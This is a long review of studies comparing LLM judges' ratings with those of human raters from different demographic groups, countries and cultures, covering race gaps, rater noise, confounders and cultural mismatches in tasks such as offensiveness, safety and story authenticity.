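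With the tasks combined, every model was closer to college-educated raters than to those with a high school education or less. For instruction-tuned models, this mostly comes from politeness, where all 12 matched college-educated raters best. On intimacy the models split evenly, and on offensiveness 9 of the 12 matched the least educated group best. The instruction-tuned models consistently matched college-educated raters only when judging the politeness of workplace emails, so it would be misleading to say they match college graduates in general. Politeness is also the task on which Schäfer found an effect of education.

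Gender made almost no difference. The average gap between men and women was below 0.01 (less than 0.04 steps), even smaller than the differences in the two earlier studies.

Age was the only rater characteristic on which base and instruction-tuned models clearly differed. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters (60–69), and most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest (18–24). The result for instruction-tuned models fits Schäfer's finding that GPT-4o and Claude were further from older raters on offensiveness. But the age group closest to instruction-tuned models changed from task to task, so their lean towards younger raters isn't stable either.

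### Base and instruction-tuned models compared

The White–Black gap is about half as large for instruction-tuned models as for base models. Most of this difference probably arises because base models spread their probability widely, and a judge that does this gets a higher s with a group that has more raters. The smaller gap is therefore only weak evidence that instruction tuning makes a judge more even-handed.

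The earlier example shows why. White and Black readers again have identical opinions, three White raters give a comment 1, 2 and 3, and one Black rater gives 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance. Consider two judges:

| Judge | s with the three White raters | Average s with the one Black rater |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each of the five ratings a probability of 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Certain of a 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

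The first judge, which resembles a base model, has a gap of 0.13 even though the groups don't differ. This is larger than the study's gap of 0.089. The second judge gives a single answer, so its s depends only on the average distance between that answer and the ratings. Averaging over more raters doesn't change the expected distance, so this judge has no gap. Instruction-tuned models are closer to the second judge, so their gaps are less sensitive to the number of raters.

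The checks by Occhipinti and colleagues support the same conclusion. With only one rating per group for each text, the base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few changed sign. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank, but the race gap still favored White raters in all 12 models, and the education gap reversed in only two. Under mode accuracy, the base models' gaps largely closed, while the instruction-tuned models' race gaps mostly grew. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore rely on the order of the groups and don't interpret the size of the gaps, so the figure of 0.19 steps is best read as a rough indication.

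The number of raters per text may also help explain why base models seemed to match the oldest raters. The 60–69 bracket covers ten years, while most younger brackets cover five, so it probably has more raters for each text.

Instruction tuning improved the match with every group, regardless of its effect on the White–Black gap. Averaged over groups, s was 0.077 higher for instruction-tuned models than for base models, or about 0.31 steps. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones also matched people better. The choice of model can therefore affect how closely a judge matches Black raters more than the gap within any one model does. A large instruction-tuned model with a White–Black gap may still be closer to Black raters than a base model with no gap.

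### Legal reasonableness

LLM judges might resemble different groups of people when the question isn't about tone. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models 25 questions about legal reasonableness, a standard that courts use when the law sets no fixed rule. Typical questions were how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home, or how many minutes a traffic stop should take. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Grok. About half of the people gave the quantity they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the one they thought ideal. Each model estimated the reasonable quantity 20 times per question.

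Patel and colleagues listed each group's typical answers to the 25 questions, rescaled them so that days and dollars counted equally, and measured how similar each list was to each model family's. Every family's answers were closer to those of men than of women, of White than of non-White people, of people aged 45 or over than of younger people, and of people with a bachelor's degree than of those with less education.

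These differences are small. Patel and colleagues simulated respondents by drawing each answer at random from a group's real answers, then compared how similar they were to the models. Similarity differed by 0.25 standard deviations for education, 0.22 for race, 0.20 for age and 0.10 for gender. If similarity is normally distributed, a simulated White respondent would be closer to the models than a simulated non-White one in about 56% of pairs, where 50% means no difference. For gender the figure would be 53%. All four differences are highly statistically significant, but this means little because the test's sample is thousands of simulated respondents, and simulating more would increase the significance without surveying another person.

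People's answers to individual questions rarely differed significantly by group. There were three exceptions: more educated people accepted higher attorneys' fees, and men accepted higher interest rates and higher prices for a permit to demonstrate. All six model families were closer to the more educated group on attorneys' fees, and four were closer to men on interest rates.

Some differences between the models and people in general were much larger. The median person considered 10 days a reasonable time for the government to detain an immigrant before deportation, and the median model answer was 90 days. People's median answer for the share of profits a car manufacturer should spend on additional safety features was 15%, and the models' was 5%. On questions like these, a model's distance from most people matters more than which group it resembles most.

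The legal results agree with the POPQUORN studies on race and, more loosely, on education. They conflict on age, because the models were closer to older people in the legal results, while GPT-4o and Claude were further from older raters on offensiveness. The legal results also show a small lean towards men, whereas Sun found a small lean towards women on politeness. A judge's match with an age group or gender on one task therefore does not reliably predict its match on another.

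### Privacy and content moderation

Privacy ratings show almost no demographic pattern. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, had 13 models and 677 people from 45 countries rate how private 250 texts were, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The texts included emails, reviews, medical questions and posts about mental health. Each received about 55 human ratings, far more than texts in POPQUORN received.

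Men and women both gave an average rating of 2.4. The averages for the five age groups were 2.3 or 2.4, and those for the five levels of education ranged from 2.3 to 2.5. Within each of the ten sources of texts, men's and women's averages differed by at most 0.1. Because the group averages are so similar, a judge can't be much closer to one than to another.

The choice of model made a much larger difference. Average ratings ranged from 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.6 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. On average, the models rated the texts as slightly more private than people did (2.6 versus 2.4).

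This is close to a null result, but it has limits. Meisenbacher and colleagues didn't ask about race, the characteristic with the most consistent gap elsewhere. They also compared averages over many texts, which can hide opposite differences on individual texts. People did disagree about the texts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39. Both the survey and the prompt used for this comparison explained each point on the scale. That leaves less to a rater's own standard than a bare question about politeness does, and may be one reason the groups were so similar.

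In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) looked at the ten largest groups of annotators by age, gender and region, and counted how many members of each were among the quarter of annotators closest to a model. With models profiled on three of its four datasets, women aged 30–50 from Oceania were the closest group and men aged 18–30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were the furthest. On the fourth dataset, the pattern varied by model. Because the two groups differ in age, gender and region, the comparison can't show which of these matters.

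### Facial attractiveness

In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) asked the newest commercial models in these comparisons (GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20) to rate the attractiveness of 102 photographed faces from 1 to 7. They compared the answers with existing ratings from 2,513 people. All of the researchers work for a company that sells beauty advice.

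The models rated the faces much higher than people did, with averages between 4.41 and 5.21 compared with 3.02, but they ranked them in a similar order. Three of the four models had an average rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.46 with individual people, higher than the 0.35 between one person and another. Grok's was 0.33.

Differences between groups of raters were marginal, and their direction depended on the measure. Rank correlation, which considers only the order of the faces, was slightly higher with women for most models. The intraclass correlation, which also depends on how close the ratings themselves are, was slightly higher with men for all four models. This could happen if, for example, women ordered the faces more like the models did, but men gave slightly higher ratings overall, closer to the models' high ratings. The intraclass correlation was also slightly higher with raters over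 30, while the rank correlation hardly changed with age.

Grandas and colleagues also ran regressions, in which men's ratings followed each model's ratings a little less closely than women's did. They describe all these effects as small and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The study has no results by the rater's race.

It is unclear whether the White–Black gap persists in the leading commercial models of 2026. The POPQUORN studies used commercial models from 2024 or earlier, the legal study used commercial models from 2025 or earlier, and the 2026 study of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy used only open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters.

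## How much of the gap is due to demographics

A judge can agree more with White raters than with Black raters for reasons that have little to do with race. The Black raters may have rated harder texts, or there may be so few of them that noise lowers the measured agreement. Two studies that each used several datasets conclude that demographics explain little of a judge's agreement with people. A study of DICES-350 concludes that the dataset is too small to settle the question, despite its many ratings.

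### One gap in five datasets

Earlier findings seemed to contradict each other. Alipour and colleagues point out that Sun and colleagues found that models' ratings were closer to women's, Schäfer and colleagues found no such effect in the same dataset, and Santy and colleagues found GPT-4 closest to Asian Americans on hate speech. Alipour and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on POPQUORN's Reddit comments, NLPositionality's hate speech texts and three older collections, with 219,359 ratings in all. Their main models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar 10.7B, a small open model. The prompts used the wording that the human raters had seen.

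The table shows GPT-4o mini's correlation with each racial group's average ratings. A dash means that the study had no results for the group.

| Dataset | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic | Black share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 | – | – | 34% |
| Measuring Hate Speech Corpus | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 9% |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 7% |
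| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.48 | – | 13% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 4% |

All three models correlated less with Black raters than with White raters in every dataset. No other difference was as consistent. Correlation with Hispanic raters was slightly higher than with White raters in one dataset and lower in two, and correlation with Asian and White raters was nearly the same in NLPositionality. The models correlated slightly more with women in four datasets and with men in the fifth.

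Alipour and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict whether a model would give exactly the same label as a particular rater. With only the rater's gender and race and the dataset as predictors, the pseudo-R² was 0.015. (Pseudo-R² is 0 if the predictors are no help at all, and higher values mean better predictions.) It rose to 0.213 when they added:

- difficulty, meaning how evenly a text's ratings are spread over the scale;
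- sensitivity, meaning how high a person's rating ranks among all ratings of the same text;
- within-group agreement, meaning how close a rating is to the average of the rater's own gender and racial group;
- the rating itself, as a control for models that tend to call everything offensive.

They conclude that difficulty, sensitivity and within-group agreement account for more of the variation than demographics do.

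The comparison is somewhat biased against demographics. The rating itself has the largest coefficient in the second regression, so the three named factors don't account for all of the 0.213. Those factors also come from the same ratings that define a match, which by itself produces some of the improvement. Someone whose rating is close to their group's average is often close to other people's ratings too, and a judge that usually gives middling answers will match that person more often.

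### Small effects and different directions

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Llama on four rating tasks: offensiveness and politeness from POPQUORN, and toxicity from NLPositionality and Wikipedia. Each model got three differently worded prompts per task. For every model and dataset, the paper estimated how likely the model was to agree with one demographic group over another. All estimates were between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference.

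These estimates appear to be regression coefficients converted to probabilities. If so, 0.55 corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. A judge that agreed with one group 60% of the time would then agree with the other about 65% of the time, so the largest gap is roughly five percentage points.

The direction of the gaps changed from dataset to dataset, but within a dataset the three models mostly leaned the same way. The study infers that the gaps come more from the texts and annotator pools than from the models. That is plausible, but the models' agreement doesn't rule out that similar training gave them a shared standard. If all three are lenient about swearing, for example, they will all be further from whichever group objects to swearing in a given dataset.

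By far the best predictor of a match was how much the human raters disagreed about the text. The paper's first version, from March 2025, concluded that under-representing particular groups was not a substantial concern. The current version is more cautious. It reports no systematic, substantial disagreement by demographics, but recommends checking for bias in each context and warns that switching models may not remove it.

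### What "small" means here

The regressions in both studies counted only exact matches, which can make a gap look smaller than it is. In Alipour's first regression, the coefficient for Black raters is −0.071, so a model that matched White raters 60% of the time would match Black raters about 58% of the time. If its misses were off by an average of 1.5 points for White raters and 2 points for Black raters, its average distance would be 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60 points for White raters and 0.42 × 2 = 0.84 points for Black raters. The gap of 0.24 points is about what Schäfer and colleagues found for offensiveness, even though the agreement rates differ by only two percentage points.

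A low pseudo-R² doesn't rule out a meaningful gap either. Imagine that a judge matches half of all raters 65% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. Most people would call ten percentage points a clear difference. But individual matches vary so much that group membership explains only about 1% of the variance:

0.05² / (0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.01

Here 0.05 is each group's distance from the overall rate of 0.6. The share of variance measures how well demographics predict a single match. A benchmark averages over thousands of verdicts, so a small but consistent lean can still affect its score.

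Human ratings of sexism show the same thing. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in whether people labeled a tweet sexist. Yet the odds that a Black rater would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a White rater. If a White rater has a 20% chance of labeling a tweet sexist, a Black rater has a 58% chance. For a tweet that almost nobody considers sexist, the same ratio only raises the chance from 1% to 5%. The group difference is therefore concentrated in borderline tweets, while most of the variance comes from the difference between clearly sexist and clearly non-sexist tweets.

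### Noise from small groups

Like absolute error, a correlation with a group's average depends on how many people are in the average. One person's rating reflects partly what the group generally thinks of the text and partly that person's own quirks. The reliability of a single rater, ρ, is the share of the variation that comes from the group's general view. Averaging k raters cancels some of the quirks and raises the reliability to

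ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The correlation that a researcher observes is then

r_observed = r_true × √ρ_k

where r_true is the correlation with the average of a very large sample of the group. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the judge's true correlation with the group is 0.8. With five raters, ρ_5 = 1.5/2.2 = 0.68, and the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.68 = 0.66. With one rater it is 0.8 × √0.3 = 0.44. A judge that matches two groups equally well would therefore appear much closer to the group with five raters per text.

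POPQUORN comes close to this, with about seven White raters and one Black rater per Reddit comment and an alpha of 0.29 for offensiveness. The next table uses each model's correlation with White raters, from Alipour's results, to estimate what its correlations with Black and Asian raters would be if the model matched all three groups equally well. The estimate assumes that ρ is 0.3 for every group and that raters were assigned to comments at random, so some comments have two or three Black raters and others have none.

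| Model | White, observed | Black, expected | Black, observed | Asian, expected | Asian, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Solar 10.7B | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Noise alone would produce the whole gap for Asian raters and most of the gap for Black raters. It would leave 0.05 to 0.07 unexplained for Black raters, compared with the raw differences of 0.21 to 0.25. The calculation is rough, and slightly lower reliability among Black raters would account for the remainder too. In Annotators with Attitudes, where a third of the raters are Black, the raw gap is only 0.06 to 0.08. White raters still outnumber Black raters two to one in that study, so some or all of that gap may also be noise.

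The White–Black gap persists in two analyses that don't use group averages, Schäfer and colleagues' regression on individual ratings and Occhipinti and colleagues' single-rating check. These are better evidence for the gap because they don't depend on how many raters a group has per text, although both results could still reflect who happened to be in the sample.

Noisy human labels also make it harder to evaluate the models. Hardy (2025) uses ratings of classroom teaching to show that when labels are unreliable, standard measures can hide both the poor labels and poor model performance.

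### What DICES-350 can and can't settle

In DICES-350, every rater rated every conversation, so no group could have received harder ones. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used the dataset in *Annotation alignment* to test GPT-4 and four other models. They removed 11 raters who almost always disagreed with the majority, which left 112 people in ten groups defined by race and gender.

GPT-4's yes-or-no safety ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average of all the raters. The correlation was 0.51 for the median individual and 0.72 for the average of three random people. When Movva and colleagues split the raters randomly into halves, the two averages had a correlation of 0.95. These human figures fit the reliability formula well. A correlation of 0.51 for one person implies ρ = 0.51² = 0.26, from which the formula predicts 0.72 for three people and 0.95 for the two halves.

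With about 11 people per group, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.53 between GPT-4 and a typical group, even if GPT-4 matched every group equally well. To see how much the correlation would vary by chance, Movva and colleagues shuffled the raters' demographic labels 5,000 times and recalculated it each time. For random groups the size of the Latina group, 99% of the correlations were between 0.44 and 0.64. GPT-4's actual correlation with each of the ten groups was within that group's range.

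The study found no significant gap, but it could have missed a fairly large one. Even if GPT-4's expected correlation with Latina women were 0.08 lower than with a random group, the result would probably still have been inside the range. Halving the width of the range would take about four times as many raters per group. Having the same people rate more texts would help much less, as with POPQUORN's emails. Movva and colleagues say that their results don't disprove meaningful differences. They also note that DICES is large enough to show that the groups rate safety differently (White men, for instance, are more likely to call a conversation safe), but not large enough to show whether GPT-4 agrees more with one of them.

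Individuals within a group also varied a lot. Across all 112 people, the correlation with GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 0.107. Within groups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.075 for Latina women to 0.132 for Asian men. If race and gender largely determined who agrees with GPT-4, people in the same group should be noticeably more alike than people in general, but in many groups they varied about as much or more.

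GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most of the raters considered unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a sensitive matter. For example, when a user confessed to cheating on his wife, the chatbot recommended open and honest communication. GPT-4 gave this the safest possible rating, but 77% of the raters called it unsafe. GPT-4 was stricter about stereotypes and about replies that failed to object to a hateful remark. A judge can therefore have a recognizable standard that doesn't belong to any particular group.

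In *AltRA-Test* (2026), three newer models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6) pass a test against the whole DICES-350 rater pool but fail it against the Latinx raters. The pool has only about 20 Latinx raters, so the failures may reflect a few individuals rather than a demographic difference.

### Confounders and mediators

A gap that isn't noise may still be due to a confounder rather than demographics. A confounder differs between the groups in a dataset and affects how often the judge's ratings match theirs, but isn't a result of group membership. For example, if the Black raters in a study happened to receive the most ambiguous comments, the judge would match them less often, but it would have matched White raters less often on those comments too. Comparing the groups on equally ambiguous comments removes the part of the gap caused by ambiguity.

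Uneven assignment of raters to texts can considerably distort estimates of demographic effects. *Who and What?* (2026) points out that raters may reflect the population across a whole dataset but not for any given text, and that many texts are rated only by people from majority groups.

A mediator, by contrast, is part of how group membership affects the match. For example, people who have often been insulted with a certain word may be quicker to find it offensive. If a group contains many such people, and the judge is more lenient than they are, their sensitivity is why the judge matches the group less well. Controlling for sensitivity would then remove a real gap.

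A regression can't separate the effect of raters' demographic group from the effect of their leniency. In a hypothetical example, a judge agrees with lenient raters 80% of the time and with strict raters 60% of the time, whatever their group.

| Group | Share of strict raters | Overall match |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 76% |
| B | 60% | 68% |

The overall gap is eight percentage points. It falls to zero after controlling for strictness, because the judge matches strict raters equally well in both groups, and lenient raters too. These numbers would be the same whether group B has more strict raters only because of how the researchers recruited them or because people in group B are stricter on average. In the first case, zero is the better estimate. In the second, the judge does match group B less well, and strictness explains why.

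DICES-350 seems to contain both mediators and confounders. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modeled how the dataset's raters reach their decisions and found that demographic groups differ systematically in the safety problems they prioritize. These priorities are probably a mediator. The study also found that some raters misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's last reply. If this mistake happened to be more common among the recruits from one group, it would be a confounder.

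All three of Alipour's factors could be properties of either the data or the group. Within-group agreement, which looks like a property of the data, may also reflect real differences among a group's members. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that treating a community as uniform overlooks such differences, and hypothesizes that members often disagree about texts containing slurs. A judge that gives one answer can't match such a community well, even if every member rates carefully.

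Controlling for difficulty can hide disagreement between groups, because the measure counts a comment as difficult when its ratings are spread out. If every White rater gives a comment 1 and every Black rater gives it 4, it counts as difficult even though nobody found it hard to rate. The 2025 study of contentious topics checked for this by leaving human disagreement out of its regressions. The demographic results barely changed, so the control was probably not hiding a large gap in the study's four datasets.

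The White–Black gap remained after Alipour and colleagues added controls, although controls can in principle erase a real gap. The coefficient for Black raters moved further from zero, from −0.071 to −0.118. For Asian raters it shrank from −0.175 to −0.127, and for Hispanic raters it went from slightly positive to not statistically significant. Some of the change for Black raters may be a side effect of the method, since logistic regression coefficients tend to grow in size when someone adds strong predictors. The measured factors don't explain the lower match with Black raters, and Alipour and colleagues suggest that others might, such as attitudes towards free speech.

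The gap before controlling for sensitivity is the right measure of whether a judge's verdicts fit Black readers less well, because those readers' sensitivity is part of what its verdicts fail to reflect. Explaining why the gap exists requires looking at how it changes with each control. Both analyses should exclude differences that come only from who rated which text.

### A study that could separate them

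To measure how much of the gap is due to demographics, a study would need to give every rater the same texts, as DICES-350 did, or assign texts at random. Either design rules out uneven difficulty as an explanation without a statistical control. The study would also need to recruit many more people, in the same way for every group. If the typical distance between a rater's scores and the judge's varies across raters as much as Schäfer and colleagues estimated for politeness, then with 200 people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.03 points, small enough to detect a gap of 0.1.

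Researchers would also need to measure possible mediators separately from the ratings they use to score the judge. They could ask beforehand about experiences of harassment and attitudes towards free speech, and estimate each person's strictness from a different set of texts. A short comprehension test would identify people who had misunderstood the task. Repeating a few texts later in the session would show how consistent each person is, which would help distinguish careless rating from a stable minority opinion.

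The gap between groups may also come from how raters interpret the instructions. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, annotated the same data several times to find out whether disagreement comes mainly from the texts, the annotators or the way the task is formulated. A study of judges could vary the instructions, giving half of the raters a bare question about offensiveness and the other half a detailed definition, with matching prompts for the judge. If the gap shrank under the detailed definition, much of it would probably come from different interpretations of the word "offensive". If it stayed the same, the groups would more likely be applying the same definition differently.

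## Judges compared with raters from different countries and cultures

Most of the ratings so far came from people in the United States. A judge can fail to match raters from other countries because it lacks information about local customs or handles the local language poorly. Even without these problems, it can apply values that people there don't share. Better training data could supply the missing facts or improve the judge's Yoruba, but no single score can match people in two countries if they value different things.

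### One set of images, two pools of raters

Many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while in mainland China convenience stores are a common source of fresh prepared meals. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around such differences, VOIR DIRE, named after the questioning of potential jurors for bias. It has 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half American and half Chinese, each with an opinion question answered on a scale from 1 to 5. They made all the images with an image generator, using the same settings to keep lighting and composition consistent.

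Five US raters and five mainland Chinese raters answered the questions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 within the US pool and 0.74 within the Chinese pool, far above the 0.29 for offensiveness in POPQUORN. But the correlation between the two pools was −0.12. Their average ratings of an image differed by 1.77 points, and by 2.89 points for Chinese food. The two pools agreed on which images were Chinese and which were American, so a failure to recognize them doesn't explain the disagreement.

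Six judges that accept images then rated everything. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout come from US companies, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash come from Chinese ones. Each judge was given ten prompts. Two contained only the question, in English or Chinese, and the other eight also included an instruction to answer as an American or a Chinese person.

Over all ten prompts, the judges' average error was 1.37 points against the US raters and 1.03 against the Chinese raters. The judges were much closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese images (0.94 versus 1.83) but slightly closer to the US raters on American images (0.87 versus 1.10).

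### Judges that rarely give low scores

Lee and colleagues trace much of this pattern to how the judges use the scale. Depending on the judge, only 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. On the 213 images that US raters scored 2 or lower on average, the judges gave a 1 or a 2 between 10% and 24% of the time.

The judges also scored the two halves of the benchmark similarly, averaging 3.84 for Chinese images and 0.16 points higher for American ones. The US raters scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese images, while the Chinese raters scored American images 0.85 points lower than Chinese images.

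A judge that avoids low scores will more closely match whichever group of raters is more lenient. Suppose a judge gives every image a 4. If US raters average 1.5 for a Chinese meal and Chinese raters average 4, the judge's error is 2.5 points against the US raters and zero against the Chinese raters. For an American meal with the opposite ratings, the judge would match the US raters instead. Which group it matches better overall therefore depends on how many images of each kind the benchmark contains and how strongly the two groups disagree about them.

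Lee and colleagues chose many of the images because they would divide the US and Chinese raters, and the largest disagreements were about Chinese images that the US raters disliked. They therefore attribute the direction of the models' lean, toward the Chinese raters, to this selection and don't conclude that models generally favor Chinese judgments.

Their check with 60 real photographs supports this caution. The judges were closer to the Chinese raters by 0.18 points on the 30 Chinese photographs and closer to the US raters by 0.39 points on the 30 American ones. Averaged over all 60, the judges were slightly closer to the US raters, the opposite of the main result.

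### The lean that remains

Lee and colleagues argue that the judges also have a cultural lean that their avoidance of low scores doesn't explain. To measure it, they placed the judges' ratings on a scale where −1 is the Chinese raters' average and +1 is the US raters' average. On Chinese images, the judges' ratings fell at −0.35, closer to the Chinese raters' average than to the US raters'.

Telling the judges to answer as Americans moved them only to −0.20. Llama 4 Scout was the only judge to pass the midpoint, at +0.13. Lee and colleagues interpret the remaining distance as a second failure, in which the judges default to one culture's norms.

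The American persona only partly corrected the judges' scores for images that US raters had scored low, which weakens this evidence. Even with the most effective version of the persona, the judges gave a 1 or a 2 to only 22% to 27% of the images that US raters had scored that low. A judge that still gives a 3 or more to about three quarters of these images will be closer to the more lenient pool of raters even if it has no cultural lean.

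Correlations are better evidence because a constant difference in strictness doesn't affect them. All six judges correlated more strongly with the Chinese raters than with the US raters. But a judge that is too generous only at the bottom of the scale doesn't differ from raters by a constant amount, so correlations don't fully separate avoidance of low scores from a cultural lean either. The avoidance of low scores is well established, and a separate cultural lean is plausible.

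### Personas and example ratings

Demographic prompting, which means telling a judge to answer as a member of a group, did improve the match here when the persona fitted the image. The average error against raters from the image's own culture was 0.81 points with a matching persona and 1.09 with the opposite persona. Adding detail to the persona or changing the language of the prompt made almost no difference.

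Lee and colleagues also searched for the judge and prompt that came closest to each pool's ratings. For US raters on American images, the smallest error was 0.59 points. On Chinese images it was 1.26 points, which came from Claude Opus 4.7 with an American persona and a prompt in Chinese.

A further test used human ratings to show the judges a group's standard. Each prompt began with five example images and their ratings, one for each point on the scale. The ratings came from either the US or the Chinese pool, and the images were either American or Chinese. All four combinations moved the judges further towards the Chinese raters on Chinese images, from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. The judges gave no more 1s and 2s than before, but the share of 5s rose by four to seven percentage points.

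Switching the example ratings from Chinese to US raters changed the judges' position only slightly, by at most 0.04. When the judges were given an American persona, adding examples moved them from −0.20 back to between −0.30 and −0.37, about where they had been on average.

Five ratings without explanations are not much evidence of a group's taste. A 2 for one meal could reflect the ingredients, the presentation or the setting. More ratings, or ratings with reasons, might work better.

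### Country of origin and the ten raters

A model's country of origin made little difference to which country's raters it matched more closely. On Chinese images, the US models' average error was 1.74 points against the US raters and 1.00 against the Chinese raters. The Chinese models' errors were 1.92 and 0.88, so both groups of models were closer to the Chinese raters. With the image and prompt held constant, origin changed the difference between the two errors by about 0.10 points and had no significant effect on correlations. GLM-5, a Chinese model, matched the US raters most closely on American images.

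The small number of raters is a more serious limitation. There were only five in each pool, all between 24 and 30, recruited through university-affiliated social media groups and familiar with both cultures. Lee and colleagues think this familiarity probably reduced the disagreement between the pools. The raters within each pool agreed closely, but they were similar to one another, and other Americans or Chinese people might disagree with them. VOIR DIRE is therefore good evidence that a judge can match one reliable pool much better than another, but weak evidence about how well judges match Americans or Chinese people in general.

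### Stories for five African communities

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to score AI-generated stories about their own communities. The raters were Hausa from Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo from Kenya, AmaXhosa from South Africa and Xichangana from Mozambique. The 199 stories were about living with diabetes, and each had four short paragraphs with pictures. Scores ran from 0 (no recognizable connection to the culture) to 100 (felt authentic).

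GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5 served as judges and used the same scale. The table gives the range across the five judges. Rater agreement is an intraclass correlation for a single rater, and judge error is the judge's average score minus the raters' average.

| Community | Raters | Rater agreement | Raters' average score | Judges' correlation with raters | Judge error |
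|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

The judges ranked Luo and Hausa stories much as the raters did, and their average scores were close. For Xichangana, all five judges gave scores in the 60s to stories that the raters scored at 24.5 on average. On the study's rubric, a score in the 20s means the cultural details are weak or generic, and one in the 60s means most of the details fit. Anyone who relied on these judges would approve stories that Xichangana readers consider inadequate.

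The judges scored Xichangana stories too high, but they scored Kikuyu stories too low, by 16 points for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would therefore improve the Xichangana results and make the Kikuyu results worse. A correct average can also be misleading. GPT-5.5's average for AmaXhosa stories almost exactly matched the raters' average, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with theirs.

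Some of the low correlations reflect noise in the human ratings. The four Xichangana raters agreed poorly about which stories were better, partly because they gave nearly all of them low scores. Averaging their scores raises the reliability to 0.66. By the formula in the previous section, a judge's observed correlation of 0.51 would be 0.51/√0.66, or about 0.63, if the ratings were perfectly reliable. For AmaXhosa, the highest correlation would rise only from 0.40 to about 0.46, so noise doesn't explain the gap between the AmaXhosa and Luo correlations.

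The low agreement among Xichangana raters matters much less for the judges' error, because raters who disagree about whether a story deserves a 20 or a 30 still agree that it doesn't deserve a 65.

The AmaXhosa correlations are also uncertain because there were only 40 stories per community. None was statistically significant after Ochieng and colleagues corrected for the 25 comparisons, but a correlation of 0.30 in a sample that small has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.56. The judges' scores may therefore still correlate moderately with AmaXhosa ratings, though two raters are too few to represent the community.

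The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese, while those for the other communities were in English. One rater said that the verb forms sounded Brazilian, and another objected to a hat worn in a hospital consultation, which is disrespectful in that community. A judge could miss the verb forms because it handles Mozambican Portuguese poorly, and the hat because it lacks information about the custom. It could also detect both and give them little weight. The results don't show which explanation is right, because language and community changed together.

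### Missing knowledge

*JuICE* (2026) tests more directly whether judges recognize cultural mistakes. It covers 1,050 chatbot responses (stories, creative ideas and advice) for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. In one example, a story set in Indonesia presents the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

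Forty-four native speakers marked cultural and linguistic errors in the responses. Two language models also proposed errors, and the final set includes only the 7,470 that every human checker accepted. Judges then had to find these errors in the full responses. Their precision is the share of the passages they flagged that match a confirmed error, and their recall is the share of confirmed errors they found. F1 combines the two:

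F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a precision of 0.46, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.51. No judge had a recall above 0.48 on errors that people had found. The six best judges found 38% to 69% of factual mistakes about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of omissions of essential cultural context. Missing knowledge could plausibly explain this gap, because a judge can check a false statement, but noticing an omission requires knowledge of what should be there.

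A native speaker working alone would probably miss some of the errors too, so these figures don't mean that the judges are half as good as people. The judges may also have flagged real errors that weren't in the set, which would lower their measured precision.

In a second *JuICE* task, judges decided whether single sentences contained an error. Most sentences had none. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85% of all the sentences correctly but found only 24% of the sentences with errors.

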